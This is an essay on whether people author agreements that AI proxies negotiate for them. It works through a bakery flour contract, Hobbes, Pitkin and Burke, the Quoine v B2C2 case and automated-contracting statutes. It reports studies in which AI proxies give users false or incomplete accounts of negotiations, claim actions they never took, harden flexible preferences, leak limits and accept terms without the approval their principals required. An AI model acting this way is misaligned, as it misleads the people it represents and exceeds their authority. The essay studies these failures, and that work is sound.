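# Human authorship and understanding of agreements negotiated by AI proxies

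## AI proxies, the people they act for, and what it takes to be a party

An AI proxy is an AI system that negotiates or concludes agreements for a person, firm or group, called the principal. The finished agreement binds the principal rather than the software. The other party to the agreement is the counterparty, which may have a proxy of its own. An intermediary is anyone or anything that stands between the parties, including the company that supplies a proxy.

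AI proxies already do business. In November 2026 Amazon introduced AI tools that can find products, review contract terms and pay on behalf of companies buying software on its AWS Marketplace. According to Shao's *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (2026), each company sets a budget and writes rules for which purchases go to a person, and it can leave whole categories to the software. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes proxies that negotiate supplier contracts for firms that are still deciding how much authority to give them. In Anthropic's office experiment *Project Deal* (2026), proxies made 186 deals over employees' real belongings without anyone's sign-off.

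### A flour contract, stage by stage

An invented example helps define the terms. A bakery owner uses 2,000 kilograms of flour a month. She buys it from a wholesaler at $0.90 a kilogram, and the wholesaler covers her losses in full if a delivery is bad. She would like to pay less, so she uses an AI proxy to seek a lower price.

**The mandate.** The bakery owner's instructions and limits are the mandate. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines it as a record that the principal creates by her own act of authorization and can revoke. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), which tests AI proxies against the duties that human agents owe, describes a form of mandate that suits the bakery. It sets a threshold for what the proxy may accept alone, a band in which it must ask, and a limit it may never cross. The owner lets the proxy accept any price up to $0.80, tells it to ask her between $0.80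 and $0.90, and forbids anything higher.

The bakery owner may not know at this point how the system has interpreted her, or what she forgot to mention. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees chatted with a proxy for about five minutes before it traded books for them. The proxy's ranking of the books then matched the person's own on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic considered that good for so short a chat, and attributed the market's shortfalls mostly to what the proxies had not learned about the people they represented. Such gaps matter little when the item is a free book, but the bakery owner said nothing about liability, because it had not crossed her mind.

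**The bargaining.** Her proxy now trades offers with the miller's, and she sees none of it. Users in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., 2026) likewise could talk privately to their proxy but never saw the exchange between the two proxies. Her proxy may say things in her name that she would not have said. In that study, proxies presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in about 17% of runs when a user was involved, against 3% when they worked from written instructions alone. One user had called a figure a strong target, not a hard minimum, but the proxy told the other side it was non-negotiable.

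The two proxies settle on a twelve-month contract with four main terms:

- a price of $0.78 a kilogram;
- a volume of 2,000 kilograms a month, which the owner pays for whether she needs it or not;
- automatic renewal for another year, unless she gives written notice 90 days before the end;
- a liability clause under which the miller owes her, for a late or contaminated delivery, no more than the price of that delivery ($1,560).

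The proxy tells the woman it represents that it has secured flour for twelve months at $0.78, 13% below her current price. This is all true, but American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, would require more of a human in that position. An agent has to keep the principal informed of the facts that matter to the job, as Cheong, Hua and colleagues summarize the law in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*.

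Pan and colleagues found that proxies gave their users a false account of the negotiation or left out an important alternative in 13% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 1.3% for the best of the eight models to 46% for the worst. Language models played the users in simple games, such as agreeing the price of a bicycle, so the average is a poor guide to how often a commercial product would mislead a real person. The gap between models is harder to dismiss, because users have no obvious way to tell how often their own proxy misleads them.

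Ratification means a principal's approval of terms that someone else negotiated. (Lawyers also use the word more narrowly, for approving after the fact something an agent did without authority.) In the bakery, nobody ratifies this contract, because the price of $0.78 is below the owner's threshold of $0.80. She approved it in advance through a rule that covered only price. Requiring a proxy to ask does not ensure that the principal approves the actual terms either. In Liu's test, some proxies accepted terms inside the ask-first band without asking, and some asked their principals to approve amounts that the counterparty had never offered.

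As flour deliveries continue and the renewal date approaches, the owner may not know the state of her own affairs, including whether anyone has sent the notice that ends the contract. In 3.3% of Pan and colleagues' runs, the proxy claimed to have done something it had not done, such as sending a counteroffer. If her proxy falsely claimed to have sent the cancellation notice, the contract would bind her for a second year.

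### What the deal is worth

A reservation value is the worst terms a principal would accept rather than walk away. The owner's is $0.90 a kilogram, since the wholesaler will always sell to her at that price. Suppose the miller would lose money below $0.70. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than no deal, and their combined gain is the surplus. Here it is 20 cents a kilogram, or $4,800 a year on 24,000 kilograms. At $0.78, the owner gets $2,880 of that and the miller $1,920. Haggling over the price alone moves money between them without changing the total.

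Liu scores a proxy by the share of the available surplus it captures for its principal:

$$\frac{v - r}{v^* - r}$$

Here $v$ is the value of the deal to the principal, $r$ is the value at her reservation point, and $v^*$ is the best value a faithful proxy could have reached. If a faithful proxy could have pushed the miller down to $0.70, the bakery's proxy scores 0.12/0.20, or 0.6.

A proxy can also score much lower on this measure if it reveals its principal's limit. A simple rule-based proxy averaged 0.70 in Liu's scenarios, but its score fell to zero when Liu added one sentence revealing the limit, because the scripted counterparty then offered exactly that limit and would not move. Liu made this counterparty harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit such a slip. Still, the 17 language models tested revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model.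 In the worst case, the bakery would get a contract at $0.90, and the owner could not tell from the price that one sentence had cost her $2,880.

The liability clause also has an unwritten cost. A material term is one that would change a reasonable principal's decision to accept. Say a contaminated delivery would cost the bakery $40,000 in recalled bread and lost customers. The wholesaler would have covered that, but the miller pays only $1,560, which leaves her with $38,440. If the chance of such a delivery is one in a hundred each year, the clause costs her $384 a year on average and the contract is still a good one. At one in ten, it costs her $3,844 a year, which is more than she saves on the flour. The average cost equals her savings when the chance is about 7.5%.

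Averages make the contract look a little better than it is, because a small business may not survive a $38,440 loss, even if that loss is unlikely. Insurance would also change the calculation. The same clause can therefore be material for one bakery and a formality for another, and a proxy that knows only about flour prices cannot tell which it is for the bakery it represents.

### The three parts of authorship

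Here, a principal is the author of an agreement if they set the aims, understand the material terms, and could have refused or changed those terms. In the bakery example, each of these conditions can hold without the other two, though they are easy to confuse.

So far, the contract in this example reflects only the owner's aims. She wanted cheaper flour and got it, but she never learned of the liability clause, and because of the threshold she had set, she was committed before she had a chance to say no.

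Suppose that the bakery belongs to a franchise. Head office's proxy negotiates a flour contract for every branch, and head office sends it to each owner with a clear explanation of every clause. The bakery's owner understands the contract fully, including what a bad delivery would cost her. But she did not choose its aims, and the franchise agreement obliges her to buy, so she is bound by a bargain that somebody else made.

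Or suppose that the proxy came with "lowest price" as its default setting and she never changed it. It shows her the finished contract and gives her a day to decline, but she is busy baking and lets the day pass. Her position is close to that of a customer facing a standard-form contract, which one side writes and offers to many people without negotiation.

The parts also depend on one another. A right to refuse is of little use to someone who does not know there is anything to refuse, and without that right, the franchise owner's understanding only lets her foresee trouble.

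A signed deal, even a profitable one, doesn't show that the principal was its author. Liu checked 13,755 agreements for three kinds of breach: terms worse than the principal's limit, a missing approval, and disclosure of something confidential. At least one breach occurred in 48% of the agreements, and 29% of the agreements with a breach still left the principal with a gain. The models were open-weight systems of moderate size running with little or no reasoning, so the 48% figure doesn't estimate how often the strongest proxies on the market commit breaches. For those proxies too, counting deals or measuring gains would not show whether a breach had occurred.

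### Three things there are to understand

"Grasping the terms" is a loose phrase. In its simplest sense, it means understanding the text. The owner, for example, can read the liability clause and say in her own words that the miller refunds the price of the delivery and nothing more.

Understanding the consequences is harder, because it takes knowledge of the bakery as well as the contract. The volume clause is one plain line, and she could know it by heart without foreseeing what would happen if she lost a café that buys her bread. If her needs fell to 1,500 kilograms of flour a month, she would still pay the miller $18,720 a year, when the wholesaler would have charged her $16,200 for the flour she actually used. The contract would then cost her $2,520 a year more than buying from the wholesaler, instead of saving her money.

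She may also not know what alternatives were offered. Suppose that in the third round the miller offered $0.80 with full liability. The mandate allowed it, but the proxy had instructions about price and held out for $0.78. The better protection would have cost her $480 a year. She cannot learn about the offer by rereading the contract, because it contains only what the two sides agreed. A faithful summary, one that states nothing the document does not support and leaves out no material term, would not help her either. The offer appears only in the record of the bargaining. This matters for the third part of authorship, because someone who wants a term changed first has to know that it could have been different.

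### Which ignorance matters

Human agents raise the same issues. Cheong and colleagues trace agency law to the fact that people could not attend to every legal decision themselves, because of distance, specialization or scale. A person who delegates sets the ends and leaves the means to someone else. A human flour broker would also have known much that the owner did not, but nobody would deny on that basis alone that the contract was hers. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) notes that institutions ratify rules rather than every action, and proposes the same for AI. The system would act freely within its limits, ask at the boundary, and escalate or abstain beyond it. An owner who wrote good limits and read nothing afterwards might then be as much a party as a company whose purchasing department signs for it.

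Without the proxy, she would probably have gone on paying $0.90, because she has no time to haggle with millers. A standard of authorship that required her to read and understand everything would disqualify a large part of ordinary commerce and leave her $2,880 a year poorer.

Only some gaps in the owner's knowledge matter. She can safely be unaware of the order in which the offers came, but not of the liability clause when the risk is one in ten. Other cases are harder, such as a term she would have accepted if anyone had asked her. On one view she has lost nothing, while on another, being asked was part of what made the contract hers. It also seems to matter who benefits from her not knowing. A broker who spares her the details is in a different position from an intermediary who profits from leaving them out.

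AI proxies change the setting in which people have usually answered this question, most obviously by negotiating faster. A broker who haggles for a week has time to telephone his principal, but a proxy that finishes in seconds must either stop and wait for its principal or rely on what she said beforehand. Matt Yanchyshyn, who runs AWS Marketplace, told Shao that "the most important thing right now in this climate is speed", and that setting the guardrails is the buyer's responsibility. Buyers may well agree about speed, though AWS runs the marketplace, so quick purchases presumably benefit it too. Reading everything afterwards is not much of a remedy, since *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all that their AI systems produce.

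The number of people who use the same proxy also matters. A broker who overlooks the risks of liability clauses harms their own clients, but if a million small businesses use a proxy that accepts such clauses as routine, all of them will be bound by one, and suppliers may learn to ask for it.

The companies that make a proxy also influence how it bargains. Agency law is built around one principal and one agent. Cheong and colleagues note that the company that trains a model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds a product on it and the user all shape what an AI proxy does, and that the user sees very little of this. They cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Even a supplier's well-meant choice affects a great many contracts. Anthropic is working out norms for how its models should negotiate with one another,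 including how often a proxy should check with its user, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Its decision would determine how much most of its users hear about their own negotiations, unless they change the setting.

Because few companies supply AI models, the owner's proxy and the miller's may also run on the same one. A human agent who serves two principals needs the informed consent of both. The bakery owner may have no way of finding out whether the proxies share a model, and so whether the question of consent arises.

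## Authorization and representation: Hobbes and Pitkin

Political theorists have long asked when one person's act counts as another's, because governments constantly make commitments in the name of people who never hear about those commitments. On Thomas Hobbes's account in *Leviathan* (1651), the flour contract is probably the bakery owner's own, including the liability clause. Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), thought that Hobbes had described only part of what representing someone involves, and on her account the contract looks much less like the owner's.

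### Hobbes on authors and actors

Hobbes sets out his theory in chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, using words from the theatre. For him, an actor is anyone who speaks or acts for someone else, and the author owns those words and actions. He compares this to owning goods. An owner has a right over a thing, while an author has a right to do an act, and Hobbes calls the right to do an act "authority". An actor with authority therefore uses the author's right, with the author's permission.

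Hobbes concludes from this that a covenant (a binding promise) an actor makes with the author's authority binds the author as fully as if the author had made it in person. The argument does not require the author to know what the actor agreed to.

For Hobbes, a covenant binds the author "so far forth as is in their commission, but no further", and the other side deals at its own risk if it doesn't know how far the commission goes. If it asks for proof of authority and gets none, neither it nor the author is bound. If it knew that it would get only the actor's word and went ahead, the covenant binds the actor, who has made himself the author.

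Suppose the bakery's proxy had signed at $0.95 a kilogram, a price the owner had forbidden. Under Hobbes's rules, she would owe nothing. The liability clause is harder, because her instructions covered price but didn't mention liability, and Hobbes gives no rule for terms the instructions leave out. She may have authorized only a price, which would put the clause outside the proxy's commission, or she may have authorized a flour contract with whatever other terms such contracts have. The second reading seems more plausible, since a year-long flour contract has to settle more than the price, and a commission that excluded every unmentioned term would authorize almost nothing.

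On the wide reading, a few minutes of setup count as authorship of the liability clause, the renewal clause and any number of later contracts that the owner never hears about. Hobbes wanted grants this broad because he was explaining how a crowd of individuals could become a state. If each of them gives a common representative "authority without stint", each owns everything the representative does. Brito Vieira and Runciman (2008) point out in *Representation*, a study of the idea's history and logic, that Hobbes let private people limit their liability to certain purposes or periods, as long as a sovereign existed to enforce the limits. The bakery owner has courts to enforce such limits, so she could have set one, but only if she had thought of it beforehand.

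*Hobbes's Concept of Representation—II* (Pitkin, 1964) describes a lopsided arrangement in which the representative exercises the right freely while the person represented carries the obligation and the responsibility. Hobbes's author needs very little of the three parts of authorship, only that she made the original grant and could have declined to.

### Things that cannot authorize

Hobbes also discusses the representation of things that cannot give authority themselves. A rector can act for a church, a master for a hospital and an overseer for a bridge. The authority comes from whoever owns or governs the thing, so such arrangements require a civil government.

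Guardians likewise act for children and for people who have lost the use of reason. Hobbes does not count these people as authors of a guardian's act unless, once they have their reason, they judge that act reasonable. Oddly, if a ten-year-old had inherited the bakery and a guardian had signed the flour contract, the child would one day get to judge the liability clause, while a competent adult owner would not.

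In Hobbes's examples, people act for things such as bridges, whereas an AI proxy is a thing that acts for a person. Under his rule about false authority, a human broker who invents a commission becomes liable himself. If software can no more be an author than a bridge can, a proxy that invents a commission cannot be held liable, and the miller must look for someone behind it who can.

### Pitkin's objection

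The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the views of representation that Pitkin distinguished. The "formalistic" view has two parts. Authorization concerns how a representative comes to hold the position, and accountability concerns whether the people represented can punish the representative or get a response. Pitkin objects that neither part covers what a representative should do between being authorized and being held to account. A proxy that bargains hard over every clause and one that signs anything under $0.80 have the same authorization, and if the owner can cancel either of them, they are equally accountable.

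One possible reply to Pitkin is that bad representation is still representation. Brito Vieira and Runciman give the example of a lawyer who handles a case badly but still represents the client until the client fires him. That seems right, but Pitkin's point still holds, because something other than the lawyer's appointment has to explain why he did the job badly.

Resemblance might supply the missing standard. On what Pitkin called the descriptive view, a good representative closely resembles the people represented. Work on AI often relies on a similar idea. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) treats representation as simulating a person's behavior closely enough to produce the same outcome, and fine-tunes language models to do this in group discussions. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* uses Pitkin to criticize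 a related enthusiasm for consulting small representative samples of the public about AI. Such a sample gives information about what people think, but nobody has authorized it to commit them to anything, and it does not have to answer to them afterwards.

A further drawback of likeness in a negotiator is that a perfect copy of the bakery owner would share her oversights. She never thought about liability, so the copy might also overlook it and sign the same contract.

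Pitkin's own account concerns what the representative does. She argues that representing people means promoting their interests while treating them as capable of judging and acting for themselves, and acting so that they do not object to what is done in their name. The representative need not consult them each time, but their wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". If ignorance counted as not objecting, a proxy could meet the no-objection condition by hiding the contract from its owner, so the sensible reading is that she would not object if she knew about the contract.

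According to Brito Vieira and Runciman, Pitkin considered the capacity to object so important that she denied small children could have representatives in this sense. She feared that politicians might otherwise start treating voters like children. Brito Vieira and Runciman think she went too far, since a parent who complains to a school about a child's teaching does seem to represent the child. But they agree that acting in someone's interest is not enough. Someone who mows the owner's lawn helps her without representing her, whereas a negotiator represents her by making her present to somebody else, in this case the miller, who will hold her to what the negotiator says.

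### Mandate and independence

Edmund Burke made the classic case for a representative's independence from voters' instructions in November 1774, just after Bristol had elected him to Parliament. The city's other member had endorsed binding instructions. Burke replied in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* that a representative should give great weight to his constituents' wishes and always put their interest before his own. But he argued that a representative also owes them his judgment as well as his hard work, and betrays them if he gives up that judgment to their opinion.

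Burke had two arguments for this, but only the first, about information, applies to a flour contract. When a representative is bound by instructions, "the determination precedes the discussion", and the people deciding may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. The bakery owner likewise gave her proxy instructions about price before the miller had offered anything. A proxy with more freedom could have weighed the miller's offer of full liability at $0.80 instead of holding out for a lower price. On average, that protection was worth its extra $480 a year if the yearly chance of a contaminated delivery was above 1.25%.

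The second argument is that Parliament is a single assembly pursuing the good of the whole nation, so its members should not act as ambassadors from hostile interests. Two proxies negotiating over flour are such ambassadors. If the bakery's proxy sought the common good of bakers and millers, its principal would have good reason to dismiss it.

Pitkin adds that Burke thought of interests as objective and impersonal, not necessarily attached to anyone in particular. On that view, a wise enough representative could identify an interest without asking the people who have it. An accountant could work out how much the bakery could lose from a bad delivery, but the accounts don't show how much its owner would pay to avoid worrying about it.

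Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when AI models exercise this kind of judgment. They generated 100 fictional American voters and had four models vote for them on policy questions. As a delegate, a model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good each vote would be for that person. In one version it scored the short-term and long-term consequences of "yes" and "no" separately, then combined them:

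$$U = \alpha\,u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}$$

The vote went to the option with the higher $U$, and a smaller $\alpha$ gave the long term more weight.

Long-term trustees moved toward the experts on questions where experts largely agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested questions, they moved toward the model's default, the position it took when it had no voter to represent. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee. Across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

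The voters were fictional and the models are now old, so the size of these shifts may not carry over to current proxies. The underlying difficulty probably remains, because a proxy acting as a trustee relies on judgment that comes largely from the company that trained it, whereas Burke called his own judgment a trust from Providence, for which he was answerable.

### Verdicts on the liability clause

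Each view raises a different question about the bakery's contract, and some of the answers depend on how likely a contaminated delivery is. The table assumes the wide reading of the owner's commission and uses average costs.

| View | Question | Risk of one in a hundred a year | Risk of one in ten a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization (Hobbes) | Did her grant cover the clause? | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | Can she call anyone to answer for it? | Only after she learns of it | Only after she learns of it |
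| Likeness | Would she have signed the same terms? | Probably, since liability had not crossed her mind | Probably, for the same reason |
| Mandate | Did the proxy follow its instructions? | Yes, on price | Yes, on price |
| Independence (Burke) | Was it the best available deal? | Yes, by about $96 a year | No, it was worse by about $3,364 a year |
| Acting for her (Pitkin) | Did it serve her, and would she accept it if she knew? | Depends on her attitude to risk | Almost certainly not |

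The first four verdicts stay the same no matter how dangerous the flour is, which is a good reason to doubt that any of them is sufficient. A strict believer in mandates could fairly object that a proxy without instructions on liability should have gone back to ask for them. But the proxy would first have to recognize that liability mattered, which takes some of the judgment Burke described.

Burke's and Pitkin's accounts give different answers in the low-risk column. The cheaper contract costs less on average, but a bad delivery could close the bakery, and a cautious owner might gladly pay $480 a year to rule that out. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that an assistant whose attitude to risk differs greatly from its user's will fail to represent that user well. A proxy that minimized average cost could make a sound business decision here that its principal would disown.

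### Who can be accountable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, distinguishes two senses of accountability. A representative may have to explain what they did and why, or may face a penalty for doing it badly. An AI proxy can explain its actions on request, but the false and incomplete reports that Pan and colleagues counted show that its principal cannot simply rely on the explanation.

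Penalties are a bigger problem. According to the editor's note to Burke's *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, his independence annoyed Bristol so much that by 1780 he had no hope of winning there, so he withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron. Even that mild punishment depended on his having something to lose. The owner can cancel her subscription, but the proxy loses nothing that it would have bargained differently to keep. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that a sanctioned AI agent could copy itself and acquire fresh credentials, much as the people behind a failed company start a new one. It suggests requiring such agents to have registered capital or insurance. That would compensate the owner, but someone other than the proxy would pay. The paper also treats sanctions as feedback from which an AI system could learn, but the supplier of a commercial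 proxy, not the customer, would normally control that learning.

David Runciman, who co-wrote the study of representation cited above, applies Hobbes's ideas to AI in *The Handover* (2023). According to a largely critical review in the New Statesman (2023), the book argues that states and corporations are already artificial agents that can act independently of the people they represent. Smith, reviewing the book for *Literary Review*, reports Runciman's view that states and corporations will be our best means of restraining AI. According to the publisher's description on Apple Books, states and corporations are defined by their ability to make their own choices and sustain the consequences. An AI proxy can't sustain the consequences, but its supplier has money, a reputation and an address for legal papers, so the supplier has to be the one accountable to the proxy's owner.

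Proposals for making AI agents accountable are often designed for people other than those the agents represent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) defines accountability as a reliable path, subject to due process, from an agent's action to a definite legal principal, and acknowledges that this principal may not be the party responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a responsible person who is liable afterwards but cannot supervise each act at machine speed. A path to the legal principal gives the miller someone to sue over the flour contract, but that person is the bakery owner, who didn't know what was in it. For Pitkin, the representative is accountable to the person represented, here the bakery owner.

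The bakery owner also has difficulty holding the supplier to account, because one cancellation among a million customers hardly matters to it. Mansbridge doubts that sanctions work well in politics either, and prefers that constituents choose representatives who already share their aims, then expect them to explain themselves. For the bakery owner, that would mean picking a good proxy at the start, so published test results on how often each proxy exceeds its limits or misleads its user might protect her better than the right to cancel.

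### Authority that can be withdrawn

A defender of blanket authorization can accept much of this and still think the contract is the owner's. Hobbes's grant is alarming because it creates an absolute duty to obey, whereas the owner can dismiss her proxy at any time. Citizens live under laws they have never read, and most accept this because they can vote out the people who pass them. John Locke, as Brito Vieira and Runciman explain, treated political power as a trust whose breach frees people from obedience. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn also defended a kind of blanket assent to standard-form contracts. Keeping the proxy month after month is a decision too. The owner may prefer baking to reading contracts, and a rule that made her approve every clause would override a choice she is entitled to make.

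This is persuasive for small, repeated purchases. If the proxy bought flour one month at a time, the liability clause would cost her about $320 a month on average, even at a risk of one in ten a year. She could also leave whenever she disliked what she saw. But she would still face the full $38,440 if the first month's flour was bad.

The argument is weaker when the owner sees very little of what her proxy does. If all she sees is a reported 13% saving, she has no reason to dismiss it. She may leave it running because she is content with it, or because she is too busy to review it. Locke faced a similar difficulty, because he never settled whether consent requires a positive act, such as voting, or whether living quietly under a government is enough.

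Withdrawing the proxy's authority also does not undo a contract that already binds. If the bakery owner dismisses the proxy on the second day, she still owes the miller for 2,000 kilograms of flour a month. Unlike a parliament, which can repeal its predecessor's laws, she cannot cancel the contract without the miller's consent. *Habermolt* (2026) describes AI representatives that speak for absent people in group deliberation, where each person can later inspect and correct what the representative said. Correction works there because the discussion is still open. To have the same power, the bakery owner would need a contract that gave her time to read it and back out, and the miller might well charge more for flour on those terms.

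## Contracts no human saw: Quoine v B2C2 and the law of agency

Now that the two proxies have concluded the flour contract, the bakery owner can escape it only if the miller agrees or the law gives her a way out. A Singapore case shows how narrow the legal ways out can be. One night in April 2017, two computer programs traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades the next day, and the company that had profited sued. It won its claim for breach of contract at trial in 2019, and the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the contract claim by four judges to one in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

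### How one ether came to cost ten bitcoin

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it as a market maker, constantly offering both to buy and to sell so that other traders could always find a partner. A program called Quoter placed Quoine's orders based on prices on other exchanges. Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that the company did about 98% of the market making on the exchange.

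B2C2, an English company, was also a market maker there. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost all of its trading software, which calculated a price from the 20 best orders on the exchange. The software would have stopped if there were no orders, and Boonen wanted it to run unattended. He therefore set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for selling one ether, a cryptocurrency that sold for about 0.04 bitcoin in April 2017. He had earlier used a number close to infinity, then about 50 bitcoin, and had settled on 10 partly so that the exchange would not reject the order.

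On April 13 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether. Nobody noticed, because the warning for this fault was switched off. Over the next six days, traders used up most of the remaining orders.

The shortage affected two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, who had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange checked whether borrowers could repay by calculating the cost of buying back the ether at the prices on its own order book. With so few orders left, the calculation went wrong for both customers. The exchange's software then began buying ether on their behalf at the best available price, without contacting them first.

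Pulsar's purchases began at about 0.039 bitcoin. The price passed 0.042 as the last of Quoine's old orders ran out, then rose to 1 bitcoin as Pulsar bought from other traders. By then B2C2's software had too few orders to read and was using Boonen's fallback price of 10 bitcoin. At 11:52 p.m. its offers were the cheapest on the exchange, and Pulsar's account bought at that price.

In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market price it would have received about 12. Pulsar had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange had no check for this and took more than 3,000 from it. At 6:15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine, with Pulsar's strong encouragement, cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back.

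### Why the majority upheld the trades

Under Quoine's terms of use, a filled order was irreversible. A month before the trades, however, Quoine had posted a risk statement on its website, which mentioned that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". Its terms also let it change the rules "with or without providing notice". All five appeal judges held that the cancellation clause did not bind B2C2, because Quoine had posted the statement without telling anyone that it altered the contract. Users did not need to have read the new term, but they needed a reasonable chance to learn of it so that they could decide whether to stay.

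Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. If one side is mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side knows it, the common law treats the contract as void because the two never agreed. Singapore also recognises unilateral mistake in equity, the body of rules that courts developed to soften the common law. In equity, a court can set the contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake, even if it didn't, and behaved unconscionably.

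Both versions depend on what somebody knew, and nobody knew about these trades at 11:52 p.m. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, first considered how such contracts form. An English court had already held that insurers were bound by policies that a program issued within limits they had set, even while they were unaware of the policies. Traders on Quoine's exchange likewise did not know whether they would make a contract or on what terms, but in the majority's view a contract still formed when one program accepted the other's offer.

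The majority then looked to the programmer's knowledge, because both programs could do only what a programmer had told them to do. They were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, had compared such programs to a kitchen blender and looked at Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the relevant code. The Singapore Court of Appeal extended the relevant period to the moment the contract was formed. Otherwise, a programmer who discovered a mistake later and left the program running to exploit it could plead that he had been innocent when he wrote it.

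The test was therefore whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he set it to take advantage of that. Thorley found this the most troubling part of the case, but he believed Boonen. Boonen had thought such trades unlikely and had not considered in detail how they might happen. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary occurred. The majority accepted these findings. Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to know of the mistake in advance.

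The majority also doubted that Pulsar had made the right kind of mistake, which had to be about the contract's terms. The exchange's software had instructions to buy at the best available price, and it did. Pulsar wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but that was a mistake about the circumstances of the contract.

B2C2 won, but it was left with a claim for damages rather than the bitcoin itself. The appeal judges rejected its argument that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it. Thorley had also refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because the price had risen so much since the trades that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

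### What the dissenting judge would have done

Jonathan Mance agreed with much of this, including that Pulsar had made no mistake about a term in the ordinary sense, but he would have let Quoine undo the trades in equity. He thought a contract should be open to cancellation if any reasonable trader, on learning what had happened, would have thought a fundamental error was the only possible explanation, as long as no innocent third party had come to depend on the contract. Boonen himself had concluded by 6:15 a.m. that such an error explained the trades.

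Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them should not have to accept every result of an obvious malfunction. He gave little weight to Quoine's carelessness because mistakes usually involve some carelessness, and the same trades could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

The majority thought that a judge who asked afterwards what the parties would have made of the price was giving them a "last look" at the trade. The parties had agreed to trade without knowing the terms, and they had not bargained for a right to review or reject the result.

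Speed also complicates Mance's solution. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin from them through nine other exchanges. Nobody argued that these sales prevented cancellation, but if the software had been faster or Quoine had discovered the trades later, there might have been little bitcoin left to return.

In the bakery example, the two approaches differ only when a term is absurd. Suppose a fault had led the proxies to agree on 250 times the real price, or $195 a kilogram. Mance would release the owner, because anyone who saw that price would know that something had broken. The majority would ask whether the people behind the miller's proxy knew of such a mistake or had set out to exploit one. If they had done neither, the owner might owe $390,000 for the first month's flour. Even under Mance's test, she would still be bound by the liability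 clause, because nobody would take it for a malfunction.

The majority's method is also hard to apply to a proxy built on a language model, which may produce different contracts from the same instructions. Nobody programmed the liability clause the way Boonen programmed his 10 bitcoin. One company trained the model, another may have built a product on it, and the miller typed some instructions, perhaps without any of them thinking about liability. Thorley expressly left open the case of a computer that "could be said to have a mind of its own". Courts will probably start with the person running the program, whom the majority's rule mentions alongside the programmer. A miller who told his proxy to look for buyers' proxies that misread decimal points would then be in a much worse position than Boonen was.

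### Statutes for contracts made by software

The United States settled by statute the basic question of whether such contracts are valid. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's overview. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, that state's version of the rule on automated deals, lets programs acting for two parties form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. The act calls these programs "electronic agents", but its drafters, who finished the text in 1999, explained that they meant tools. In their view, the intention that a contract needs comes from a person's programming and use of the machine.

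Section 14 removes only the objection that no human saw the flour contract. Ordinary contract law still governs the terms, so a court could refuse to enforce a clause it found unconscionable. It probably wouldn't find the miller's limit on liability unconscionable, because the contract is between two businesses.

Section 10 of the same statute lets people undo certain errors. Suppose the owner orders flour herself on the miller's automated website and types 20,000 kilograms instead of 2,000. She can undo the order if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, provided she tells the miller promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning the flour, and has not used any of it. The miller cannot take this right away by contract, but it does not apply if his site shows her a confirmation screen. If she clicks through that screen without looking, she has to rely on the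 general law of mistake.

The rule covers an error that a person makes when dealing with someone else's program. If her own proxy mistakenly orders 20,000 kilograms, the rule doesn't apply, because the drafters left errors by software to the general law of mistake. On this point, someone who buys through a proxy has less protection than someone who buys directly.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a newer set of rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it, and it expressly covers non-deterministic systems. Article 5, much like section 14, provides that a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose act a system's action is. If they haven't, the act belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. Relevant factors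 include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person who used the system need not know what it did, and cannot disown an act merely because it was unexpected.

Unexpected acts have a rule of their own in Article 8, which countries may leave out. It stops the other party from relying on an act if two conditions hold:

- the person whose system acted could not reasonably have expected it;
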